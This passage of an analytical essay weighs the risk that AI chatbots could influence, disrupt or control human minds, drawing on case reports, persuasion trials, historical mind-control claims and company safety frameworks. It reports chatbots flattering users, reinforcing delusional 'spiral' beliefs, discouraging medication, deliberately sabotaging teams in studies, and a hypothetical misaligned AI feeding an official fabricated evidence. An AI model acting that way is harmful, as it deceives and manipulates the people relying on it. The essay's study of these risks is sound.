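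Oddly, many strangers arrived at the same mythology. Prior illness can explain some of this. Lopez thought the strongest predictors were mental illness or brain injury, heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, and an interest in mysticism, but she had no comparison group and had to rely on what people revealed about themselves online. Illness might make someone receptive to a mystical chatbot, but it would not explain why thousands of people chose spirals in the same spring.

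The belief also spread from person to person. Users founded forums and websites for it, and in the few transcripts Lopez could find, the user had often started with a seed copied from somebody else. Users repeated the same phrases, much like the teenagers who shouted a YouTuber's catchphrases. But some were upset to find that other people had posted "their" insights, which suggests that they had reached those insights independently, unless they had forgotten reading them elsewhere.

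A tendency in the model would better explain the shared imagery. Lopez traced almost all the cases to ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, and thought it was nearly the only model that produced these characters unprompted. People who had never met could get the same imagery because they were all talking to the same program. Lopez sees a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude models, which have drifted into talk of spiritual bliss. The graded conversations in which GPT-4o claimed to be conscious also support this explanation, because they did not depend on which Reddit users Lopez happened to find.

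The timing suggests that the model was responsible, but not the update that OpenAI withdrew. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, more than three weeks before that update. She suspects an earlier one, from 27 March. The posts became less frequent in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, although alarming press coverage that summer may also have put people off. Some users mourned the model as a friend or lover. They campaigned for its return, and OpenAI brought it back within days. Their grief is some of the clearest evidence that people had become attached to a particular chatbot.

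The most likely explanation combines all three causes. GPT-4o probably supplied the imagery, Reddit spread it and made it more uniform, and illness or drug use made some people more susceptible.

Lopez calls most of these characters parasites because they reinforce false beliefs and get their users to spread them. A commenter objected that somebody who sincerely believes a conscious being is in trouble will naturally try to help it, and compared her account to a description of Christians that never mentions what they believe. Lopez answered that a user's good motives don't make the relationship harmless, and that many users also enjoyed feeling newly important. She considers whether the characters were deliberately recruiting helpers, which would be much closer to mind control, but thinks it more likely that nobody planned it. Her evidence can be explained without a plan, because if a chatbot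 produces thousands of texts, those that ask readers to pass them on will tend to spread furthest.

### Rare cases and missing comparisons

Case reports can show how badly a single conversation can go, which the averages in persuasion trials hide. The London transcript shows that ChatGPT discouraged a manic man from taking his medicine, a serious fault in the product whether or not the chatbot made him ill. No one at OpenAI wanted him to refuse the medicine, so this was disruption with some influence rather than control.

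Case reports cannot show how Ms. A would have fared that night without a chatbot. They are also one-sided, because doctors seldom publish reports about patients whom a chatbot helped, for example by persuading them to sleep. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. This should help show whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first.

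OpenAI could make a more direct comparison. Before it released the April update, it gave the new version to a small group of users while others kept the old one. If it assigned the groups at random, as companies usually do in such tests, it could check whether signs of psychosis were more common among users of the flattering new version. Its account of the failure includes no such check. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 per cent, about 70 people in a group of 100,000 would show possible signs in an ordinary week. With groups that size, OpenAI could easily detect a doubling but could not distinguish a rise of a tenth from chance.

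## Turning the record into a probability

Comparing two versions of ChatGPT could show whether one of them makes people ill. Nobody has run a similar test of whether an AI system can control a chosen person, so for now an estimate has to start from the results of earlier techniques.

The table scores each case separately for the three kinds of claim. "Shown" means there is good evidence that the technique had the effect. "Not shown" covers claims that failed a fair test and claims that nobody tested properly. A dash means the claim played no real part in the case.

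| Case | Influence | Disruption | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicary's cinema messages | Not shown | – | Not shown |
| Hidden words in laboratory experiments | Shown, but small | – | – |
| Subliminal self-help tapes | Not shown | – | – |
| Backward messages in music | Not shown | – | Not shown |
| Korean War "brainwashing" | Shown, seldom lasting | Shown | Not shown |
| ARTICHOKE interrogations | Unclear | Shown | Not shown |
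| MKUltra | Unclear | Shown | Not shown |
| Hypnotic compulsion | No more than ordinary obedience | – | Not shown |
| Microwaves at the Moscow embassy | – | Not shown | Not shown |
| Mobile phone signals | – | Not shown | – |
| The *Pokémon* broadcast | – | Shown for the first wave | – |
| Cambridge Analytica | Plausible, never measured | – | Not shown |
| Havana syndrome | – | Open | – |

Eight of the 13 cases involved a claim of control, and none of the eight succeeded. In some, such as Vicary's, the claim came from worried onlookers. Those cases still belong in the count because many of the people who warn about AI are also onlookers.

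### From eight failures to a number

The success rate so far is 0 in 8, but zero would be a bad prior. Multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so no evidence could ever change the estimate. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoided this problem by assuming that, before the first case, every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. His rule then gives

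chance of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2) = 1 ÷ 10 = 10 per cent

A later rule, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, starts by giving more weight to very low and very high success rates than to middling ones. That suits techniques that tend either to work or not to work. It adds half a success and half a failure to the record:

(successes + 0.5) ÷ (cases + 1) = 0.5 ÷ 9 = about 5.6 per cent

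The two answers differ by almost a factor of two, although both use the same eight cases. With no successes on record, the numerator comes entirely from the starting assumption. Eight cases are also a small sample. If one control technique in five worked, all eight would still fail about 17 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 8).

Both rules treat the cases as independent trials, but some of the cases are related. ARTICHOKE and MKUltra were successive projects of one agency, and if drugs cannot control minds, both failed for the same reason. The scare over Korea helped start both projects, and the CIA's hypnosis experiments were part of the same search. Merging related cases raises the estimate because it leaves fewer failures to count.

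| Way of counting | Cases | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each case separately | 8 | 10% | 5.6% |
| ARTICHOKE and MKUltra as one | 7 | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Four families: hidden messages; prisons, drugs and hypnosis; microwaves; targeted advertising | 4 | 16.7% | 10% |
| Each of MKUltra's 149 subprojects as a case | 156 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The last row is hard to defend, since nobody knows what most of the subprojects found, but it shows how much the result can change when the cases are counted differently. The 5.6 per cent is therefore an illustration of how to reason from the record, not a measurement. It is the chance that a newly proposed control technique works, as judged by someone who knows nothing else about it.

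Havana syndrome has no entry in the control column, so it does not affect this figure. It could change the figure for disruption, which is 64 per cent under the Jeffreys rule, based on four successes in six settled cases. Proof of an attack would raise that to 69 per cent, and proof that there was none would lower it to 56 per cent.

### What would move the estimate

A probability of 5.6 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 17. Suppose prominent people become alarmed about a new technique, and that 96 per cent of genuine control techniques and 80 per cent of false ones would cause such alarm. (These numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 96 ÷ 80, or 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 17 and the probability rises to about 6.6 per cent.

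Alarm is weak evidence because false claims cause it easily. All eight control claims in the table frightened people, including senators, preachers and the head of the CIA. People usually react to what a technique would mean if it worked, and they can do that before anyone has tested it. The rate of alarm over false claims is unknown, since a claim that frightened nobody is unlikely to appear in a history of mind control.

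A strong blinded trial would provide much stronger evidence. The operator would name the targets and the belief in advance, and the targets would have agreed to take part and resolved to resist. Half of them, chosen at random, would get the real technique and the rest a convincing substitute. Months later, interviewers who did not know who had received which would find out what everyone believed. Suppose that a real control technique would pass this test 80 per cent of the time and a false one 4 per cent. A pass would then multiply the odds by 20, making them 20 to 17, a probability of about 54 per cent. A second success by an independent team would raise the probability to 96 per cent. If the first trial failed instead, the probability would fall to about 1.2 per cent.

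No published trial of AI persuasion, including the manipulation tests by Akbulut and colleagues, had this design.

### Missing successes and changing verdicts

The eight cases are famous, so they are a poor sample of all the techniques people have tried. A secret programme that drugged strangers and achieved nothing makes a good story. People usually call the techniques that worked something other than mind control.

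Anaesthesia is one example. By 1850 surgeons were using a vapour to keep patients still while they removed a leg, an idea that a sensible person might have dismissed in 1800. An anaesthetist chooses the person and the effect in advance and almost always succeeds, which is a better record than any in the table. But the patient has consented, and the drug takes away his ability to act without giving him a new belief, so anaesthesia counts as successful disruption, not control.

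Addiction comes closer to control, since many smokers keep buying cigarettes for years after deciding to stop, against their own wishes and in the seller's interest. But a cigarette company cannot make a particular non-smoker start, and nicotine compels only one kind of behaviour. Counting nicotine as a success anyway would give one success in nine cases and raise the Jeffreys estimate from 5.6 to 15 per cent.

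Cults raise the same doubt. Charles Manson's followers killed for him, a degree of control that Gottlieb never achieved with a drug. But they were the ones who had joined him and stayed, and nobody knows how many others he tried to win over. His case shows that one person can gain terrible power over a few others, but not that he could have gained it over anyone he chose.

Some failures are missing too, such as the love potions, seduction manuals and stage hypnosis courses that did nothing. Including them would lower the estimate again. Nobody has compiled a list full enough to show which omission matters more.

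The verdicts themselves may also be wrong. Early verdicts on kuru and Havana syndrome did not last, and MKUltra's burned files could have held a small success. Suppose that each of the eight control verdicts has a 5 per cent chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least one verdict is wrong. The expected number of hidden successes is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, and adding it to the Jeffreys formula gives

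(0.4 + 0.5) ÷ 9 = 10 per cent

So a modest allowance for error nearly doubles the estimate. Calculations based on a record with no successes generally have this weakness, because even a small chance of having missed one makes a large difference to the result.

### The reference class problem

A 50-year-old man wants to know his chance of living to 80. He smokes, he runs marathons, and both of his parents lived past 90. Each fact puts him in a group with a different survival rate, and too few people may belong to all three groups to give a useful rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

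The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem, the difficulty of deciding which past cases to count, troubles everyone who uses probabilities, not only those who define probability as a frequency. Take someone who thinks of a probability as her own degree of belief. If her beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, she can pick almost any number, and the number will be a poor guide to action. If she has to base it on past frequencies, she must decide which ones to use.

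Doctors face this problem whenever they apply a trial's results to one patient. Jonathan Fuller proposed that they treat the probability as a degree of belief about that patient. Devanesan (2023) replies that the doctor still has the difficult task of deciding which facts should constrain that belief.

Hájek offered a partial solution: treat every probability as conditional. The chance that a technique works given that it resembles the eight cases can then differ, without contradiction, from the chance that it works given that a machine carries it out. Hájek accepted that this does not settle which probability a person should act on.

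Forecasters face the same difficulty when they start from the "outside view", the rate at which similar events have happened before. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that they must first decide which events are similar, so they are already making a judgement about the case before they count anything. It concludes that there is no single outside view to start from.

Critics go further and say each side picks the class of past cases that suits it. People who doubt the danger of AI cite Vicary, people who fear it cite the times machines surprised the experts, and each side accuses the other of ignoring history. On this view, past cases are useful only when they are as similar to the new one as they are to each other. A builder who ran about three weeks late on each of his last 12 kitchens will probably run late on the next. Flashes on a cinema screen, doses of LSD and microwave beams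 are much less alike than those kitchens are.

The critics are right that the estimate is too imprecise to defend 5.6 per cent over 8. But ignoring the record means relying on intuition, which led Senator Potter to think that a cinema projector might determine which beer people chose. The choice of reference class need not be arbitrary. Sorting cases by what the technique was supposed to do, before looking at how they turned out, rules out some convenient choices, as does calculating the probability for the class the other side prefers.

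Mass propaganda is one rival comparison. Amodei warned of people drawn into an ideology over months or years, which is more like a state's control of its schools and newspapers than a message flashed on a cinema screen. Such states have won sincere belief from many of their citizens, but they have also employed informers and secret police, which they would hardly have needed if propaganda worked on nearly everyone. If a historian judged that 3 out of 10 such campaigns had converted most of their audience (these figures are invented), the Jeffreys rule would give 3.5 ÷ 11, or about 32 per cent. That prior is for persuading a population and would be too high for a claim about one chosen person who is determined to resist.

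Another rival class is past forecasts that AI would fail at something. Sceptics doubted that computers would beat the best human players at chess and Go, but computers did so in 1997 and 2016. If 9 in 10 such forecasts had turned out wrong, the rule would give an 86 per cent chance that AI will do the next thing sceptics call impossible. This class has selection effects too, because people enjoy retelling sceptics' mistakes. Enthusiasts have also been wrong. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

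The tasks also differ. People could already play chess and Go well, so a machine only had to play better. No person has demonstrated reliable control over strangers, and such control may be impossible. Winning debates is more like chess, and AI has already beaten champion debaters.

Someone who cannot decide between the classes could average them. With a weight of 70 per cent on the eight cases, 20 per cent on propaganda and 10 per cent on failed forecasts, the result is

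0.7 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 32 + 0.1 × 86 = about 19 per cent

Nearly half of that comes from the class with the smallest weight. Two reasonable people could therefore disagree by a factor of three before seeing any evidence about AI. Strong evidence would bring their estimates closer. After two successful blinded trials like the one described above, a person who started at 5.6 per cent would be at 96 per cent, and one who started at 32 per cent would be above 99 per cent.

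### Acting on a low probability

Some decisions do not depend on who is right about the prior. Imagine a safeguard that costs £1 million and would halve the chance of a harm worth £100 million. It is worth buying if

probability × 0.5 × £100 million > £1 million

which is true for any probability above 2 per cent. At 5.6 per cent or at 19, the answer is the same. If the safeguard cost £6 million, the threshold would be 12 per cent and the argument over reference classes would decide the matter. A low probability of control is therefore a reason to prefer cheap precautions to expensive ones, but seldom a reason to take none. Many precautions would also reduce the harm from influence and disruption, which are much more likely.

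European law follows this pattern, since proving a violation doesn't require proving control. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause somebody significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

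A deceptive chatbot could meet all of these conditions even if it pushed only 3 in 100 customers into ruinous loans, while a chatbot that honestly persuaded half of its users to sign a petition would not. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act*, the ban took effect on 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue.

The Act does not define "subliminal techniques". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, European Commission guidelines interpret the phrase as covert techniques that can get past a person's rational defences. The ban also covers techniques that the person knows about but cannot resist, which is close to a definition of control. Even if no such technique exists, the ban places little burden on honest companies.

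The ban may be hard to enforce against the harms that people already report. A regulator who blamed a chatbot for a user's ruinous decision would have to show that the user would not have made it without the chatbot, and case reports cannot show this.

AI companies have treated manipulation less consistently. The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks from its models, tracked persuasion as one of those risks. The top level, "Critical", effectively described mind control. The blogger thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

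OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) restricted the rules to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

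Persuasion is measurable, as the trials with sliders and petitions showed. It probably fits the last criterion worst, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back. The effect of a ten-minute chat, for example, mostly fades within months. But if a government used the same tools to entrench itself, its opponents might never get the chance to reverse the change.

The blogger found OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive", and reported that an assessment of it generated by OpenAI's o3 model included a recommendation to restore the category. That output is weak evidence, because chatbots tend to produce answers that match the user's views. Fortune (2025) quoted a more neutral reading from Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Fortune also reported that Steven Adler, a former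 safety researcher at OpenAI, had complained that the new rules no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. This matters for persuasion because Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger one.

OpenAI has since listed manipulation as a risk again, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian legal requirements. The framework lists four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. A sample framework by the AI evaluation group METR (2025), based mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI companies, also includes manipulation among its four main risks, which suggests that OpenAI restored it because of the European code.

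However, OpenAI has estimated the probability and severity of the other three risks and set out tiers of capability for them, but has done neither for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that watching for misuse after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Monitoring could well catch an organised influence campaign, which needs many accounts and leaves traces in them, but it is less suited to finding out how persuasive a model is before millions of people start talking to it.

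In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks, partly because of preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI acted on that possibility without proof. It no longer has a "Critical" level for persuasion, so an equally worrying result from a persuasion trial would not set off the same procedure.

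Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. This is a standard for influence, which a model could meet by shifting the beliefs and behavior of a modest share of a very large audience without controlling anyone. The company tests for it by measuring how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they work (Google DeepMind, 2026).

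The framework recommends moderately strict security for a model that crosses the threshold, enough to keep it from dishonest employees and well-funded criminals. It recommends stricter security for models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind justifies the difference by arguing that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. The persuasion trials give the second argument some support, since warning people beforehand gave them some protection. But society can only defend itself against campaigns it notices, and private conversations are harder to monitor than television.

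Google DeepMind also calls its threshold exploratory, and its own staff decide whether a model has reached it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, objects that outsiders have little means of holding the company to account. Google's framework has a second, lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers significant but not severe harm, but it has no such lower threshold for manipulation. A model that deranged or defrauded a few hundred people could therefore stay below every threshold in the framework, although Google's other policies might still apply to it.

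## Where AI differs from the earlier cases

Eight failed control techniques are a good guide to AI only if AI resembles them. People who expect AI to be more effective point to several differences. A chatbot can adjust to its listener and talk to them in private for months, and developers can train it on what persuades people. AI agents can act through a person's accounts, and outsiders can test AI openly.

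### Adjusting to the listener

Vicary's projector would have flashed the same words whether or not the audience was thirsty. A chatbot can adapt each message to the person's last reply, dropping an argument that failed and answering the objection they raised. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you* (Lachman, 2026) contrasts a billboard, whose motive is obvious, with a pitch that plays on the listener's own fears in the voice of a trusted friend.

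Like chatbots, interrogators in North Korea could adjust their approach to each person's reactions. They also had total power over their prisoners, yet about half of the airmen they accused of germ warfare never confessed. A chatbot doesn't have that power over its users, but it can talk to millions of them at once.

Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that in the largest set of trials, chatting with a model changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a single message from it. Some of that gain may have come from the extra facts in a longer exchange, since telling the models about each participant beforehand added less than half a point to the change in opinion.

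People also behave differently towards a machine. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), volunteers discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing because they assumed the AI's position was fixed. Since the model had fewer objections to adapt its replies to, the volunteers' lower resistance probably mattered more here than clever replies.

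In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked normally with teams of people for 10 rounds of a task, then spent 15 rounds trying to lower their scores, adjusting its behavior with a model of how people had responded to it. Scores fell below the level projected from the early rounds. An assistant that had learned from data did more damage than one built on a psychological theory. The study had only 25 teams, and because it had no separate comparison group for the projection, tiredness could explain part of the fall. The decisions the assistant influenced were in a game, and no participant had set out to resist.

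### Training on what persuades

Developers can also reward a model for messages that get results. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with advertisements. Meta collected past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained one model to predict which wording would get more clicks. It then trained a second model to write text that the first would score highly.

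In early 2024 Meta gave this ad-writing model to a random half of about 35,000 advertisers. The rest got a model that had only learned to imitate good advertisements. About 3.3 per cent of views led to a click in the first group, compared with about 3.1 per cent in the second, or two extra clicks per thousand views. The relative increase was 6.7 per cent, though the data were compatible with anything from under 1 to about 13 per cent. Meta stands to gain from the result, but it reported the comparison group and the uncertainty that Vicary left out.

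This is good evidence of influence from a single round of training on old data. Further rounds, in which the model learned from its own advertisements, might have a larger effect. But in the political trials, extra training for persuasion helped small models a good deal and barely helped the best commercial ones.

Developers may also have little to gain from teaching models the techniques psychologists already know. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested manipulative chatbots on 233 people making financial and emotional decisions. A chatbot with only a hidden aim swayed people about as well as one that also used established psychological strategies. Models would probably have to learn new techniques in training to go from influencing people to controlling them.

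### The comparison with mathematics

AI systems have proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Human failure in a field is therefore weak evidence that AI will fail in it, and the failures of advertisers, hypnotists and spies may show only the limits of human persuaders. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, expects AI to go well beyond those limits without any trick that hijacks the brain. Linch gives the examples of an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy.

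In short written conversations, AI is already more persuasive than everyone tested. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people individually. The best, a coached debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. This advantage is real, but it seems to come largely from supplying more facts in the time available, and there is little sign of a deeper skill that people lack.

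The main objection to the comparison is that a model gets less immediate feedback on persuasion than on formal proofs. A computer can check a formal proof at once, so a model can make a huge number of attempts and learn from every one. *Where is all the AI persuasion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats persuasion as one of the "fuzzy" tasks, where results are hard to evaluate. For example, nobody can check at once whether a person will still hold a new opinion next year.

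The signal is also noisy. Suppose that individual changes of opinion have a typical spread of 25 points (an invented figure), and that a developer wants to know whether one version of a chatbot persuades people by 1 point more than another. A common rule of thumb for a reliable test is

people needed per version = 16 × (spread ÷ difference)² = 16 × 25² = 10,000

In the trials against human experts, the AI's effect shrank to about 15 per cent of its original size within months. If the 1-point advantage shrinks by the same proportion, to 0.15 points, the developer needs about 440,000 people per version and has to wait most of a year for the result. Even Meta trained its model on clicks because purchases, which it would have preferred to use, were too rare and too noisy.

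Simulated people could speed this up. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to persuade another language model that played the listener, and the small model became much more persuasive, though still less so than leading models. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) rewarded a model for persuading simulated people to donate and penalised it if they later changed their minds. A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which remark worked, so *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured the simulated listener's internal probabilities after every turn.

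These methods give feedback in seconds, but a persuader trained on a simulation may learn to exploit the simulation's quirks. A language model playing a sceptical voter might be persuaded by an argument that would bore a real voter. Developers could correct the simulation using records of real conversations. The objection about feedback would weaken as the simulation became better at predicting real people's later opinions.

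Mass deployment also weakens the objection, since a popular chatbot could supply 440,000 users in an afternoon. The company would still have to wait for lasting effects and find out what its users believed. Clicks, ratings and time spent are much easier to measure, and when OpenAI trained a model on users' ratings, the model learned to flatter them. A model deployed on this scale could quickly learn to hold people's attention, which is a route to influence and perhaps disruption, but it would be slower to learn how to instil lasting beliefs that the company had chosen.

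In December 2026, Linch added that recent evidence of rapid progress made superhuman persuasion seem somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. If automated researchers come first, they could work on better simulations of people.

### Whether brains have exploitable inputs

*Levels of superpersuasion*, a forum essay, sets out the most radical argument for control. The argument is that because a brain is a physical system, for anything a person is able to do, there must be some brain state that would lead to it. An AI would then only have to work out what that state is and bring it about through words or sounds. Images that fool machines make the idea more plausible. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any system, human or machine, that sorts complex inputs into categories and sometimes makes mistakes must have weak points of this kind.

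The kind of flashing that caused seizures among *Pokémon* viewers is a well-known example of such an input for people. It disrupts a small minority and cannot make anybody do a chosen thing. According to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, broadcasting rules now guard against it by restricting flashes faster than three a second and flashes that fill more than a quarter of the screen, and seizures blamed on television fell in Japan after the rules came in.

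An exploitable input may exist even if nobody can find it. An attacker trying to fool image-recognition software can work from a copy of the software or a close substitute. Nobody has a copy of a particular person's brain, and a person remembers failed attempts and may become suspicious.

*Levels of superpersuasion* adds that behaviour may be as chaotic as the weather, that simulating a brain may take too much computing power, and that a conversation may carry too little information in either direction. By analogy, two computers can show identical screens while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other. The essay quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find "10 words that will make me kill myself". It compares an AI limited to text with a brilliant chess program playing with half its pieces.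 But a limit of a few hundred words is artificial, because an AI may talk with someone for months, and preachers and revolutionaries have changed lives with words.

The experiments on people have found only weak effects. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that altered images biased people who answered quickly, but the bias among those who answered slowly was not statistically significant. Veerabadran and colleagues later found a slight bias even with unlimited time. Their results suggest that people's errors are most like those of software that relies more on shape, so a picture of an omelette altered to make software label it a cat may also look slightly more like a cat to people. Such a resemblance would be much less useful to an attacker than a hidden trigger.

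*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and Srikant, 2024) describes the closest experiment with language. The researchers used a language model to predict how strongly the brain's language areas would respond to a sentence, and searched about 1.8 million sentences for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses. When they scanned three new volunteers, the sentences chosen to excite these areas produced responses 86 per cent above the average for ordinary sentences, and those chosen to quiet them produced responses 98 per cent below it.

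The paper describes this as the ability to "noninvasively control neural activity", which sounds like mind control, but the response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) remarks that "the language network is not the whole mind". A strange sentence can increase activity in a reader's language areas without making her believe it.

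The argument from physics therefore shows only that nobody can rule out control in principle. It does little to raise the probability that a chatbot will control someone's mind through text.

### Months of private contact

More than a billion people use AI, and some confide in the same chatbot every day. *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) compares chatbots to millions of trained case officers, the intelligence officers who recruit and run agents. A case officer may spend months learning what a target wants, and a chatbot can do so for at least as long.

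However, a case officer can also offer money or a way out of trouble, and looks for targets who already have a reason to betray their country. *Levels of superpersuasion* likewise argues that much human persuasion is an exchange, and that an AI cannot provide money or status through intelligence alone. An AI can provide company and useful advice, and some users valued these enough to mourn GPT-4o.

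The trials provide little evidence about such relationships because the persuaders were strangers to the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective, and that nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Their AI's effect after several months was 1.9 points. Ten conversations on one subject would have a total effect of 19 points if each had that effect and the effects added up, but the total might stay close to 2 if the later conversations mostly repeated the earlier ones. The eight-week trial of hidden persuasion found almost no effect, but its chatbot seldom raised the subject.

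Scale matters more for influence than for control. A technique that won over 1 user in 10,000 would gain 100,000 followers among a billion users, enough for a dangerous movement. An operator who needed one particular judge or general would still have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Scale is also easier to reach with AI than it was with subliminal advertising. Vicary would have needed every cinema to cooperate, but the companies that supply AI models could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

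### How hard people are to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that fears of mass persuasion rest on a mistaken view of people. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with him, says his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that it is very difficult to persuade large numbers of people, and that if anything we are too hard to influence. Mercier argues that people compare a new claim with what they already believe, ask whether its source is competent and well meaning, and check more carefully when they have something to lose by being wrong. He also argues that our ancestors would have stopped listening to others if doing so had usually harmed them.

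On this view, successful propaganda mostly tells people what they already wanted to hear. The record fits this view fairly well, including the prisoners who went back to their old beliefs after leaving Korea and the campaign advertising that changed few votes.

Critics reply that our defences evolved to judge people. A chatbot is fluent and patient, and it seems to have nothing to gain. Those are good signs in a human adviser, but a company can build them into any model, including one it has trained to sell something. Tomaino's volunteers were less wary when they thought they were talking to a machine, and the readers in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials were poor at noticing false claims.

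Mercier can answer that few people care deeply about the best time to exercise or have firm views on an unfamiliar policy. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. People who lose their savings to fraudsters are a harder case for him, because they cared about the money. They are a small minority, which is compatible with a theory about most people, but such a theory doesn't rule out rare, severe harm.

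Each extra checkable claim also seems to persuade less than the one before. Across the groups that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Roughly tripling the claims, from about 12 to 37, went with a gain of about 4 points. Another 4 points would take another tripling, to about 114. The AI wrote some 1,800 words in a typical 14-minute conversation, at 294 words a turn for about six turns. Tripling that gives 5,400 words, or almost 390 a minute, which is faster than most people read. An AI might avoid this limit by choosing better facts rather than adding more.

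Outside the laboratory, getting people's attention is the harder problem. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but modest, given that the AI itself costs almost nothing to run. Tadepalli reports that one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections sent chatbot text messages and got replies from 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted. Only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied, or two or three of every 1,000 voters targeted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

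Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and the advertising was cheaply made video rather than conversation with an AI. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, puts AI's overall persuasive ability between an average person's and an average professional's, giving more weight to the small effects seen in the real world than to the trials.

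### Acting without changing anyone's mind

An AI agent can send email or buy things through accounts that its user has connected to it. An attacker who gains control of the agent can do the same in the user's name. The attacker then gets the outcome a mind controller would want without changing the user's beliefs or wishes.

This is closer to forging a signature than to hypnosis. A sensible prior would come from the history of forgery, computer fraud and dishonest secretaries, which includes many successes, so the low estimate for mind control does not apply.

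An attacker can also mislead users by misleading their AI assistant. *Laundering AI Authority* describes slightly altered pictures that look normal to people but cause an AI system to misidentify what they show. Someone who asks the system to check a photograph or compare two products then gets a confident false answer. Such alterations affect software much more than people, so a picture that would not mislead a person directly may still mislead her through an assistant she trusts. This is influence rather than mind control because she can still seek a second opinion, though she may have asked the assistant so that she wouldn't have to check for herself.

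An assistant that handles most of a person's information could go further. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI probably couldn't convince people that 1+1=3, but could get most people to do something "slightly crazy". Its example is an AI telling an official that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him, and supplying the evidence. If the same system sorts the official's mail and searches his files, he has little to compare its story with, and Mercier's defences depend on such comparisons. This is the most plausible route to control because the target and the outcome are both chosen in advance. But it requires the official to be unusually dependent on the system, and he might still uncover the deception by calling the adviser.

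### Testing in the open

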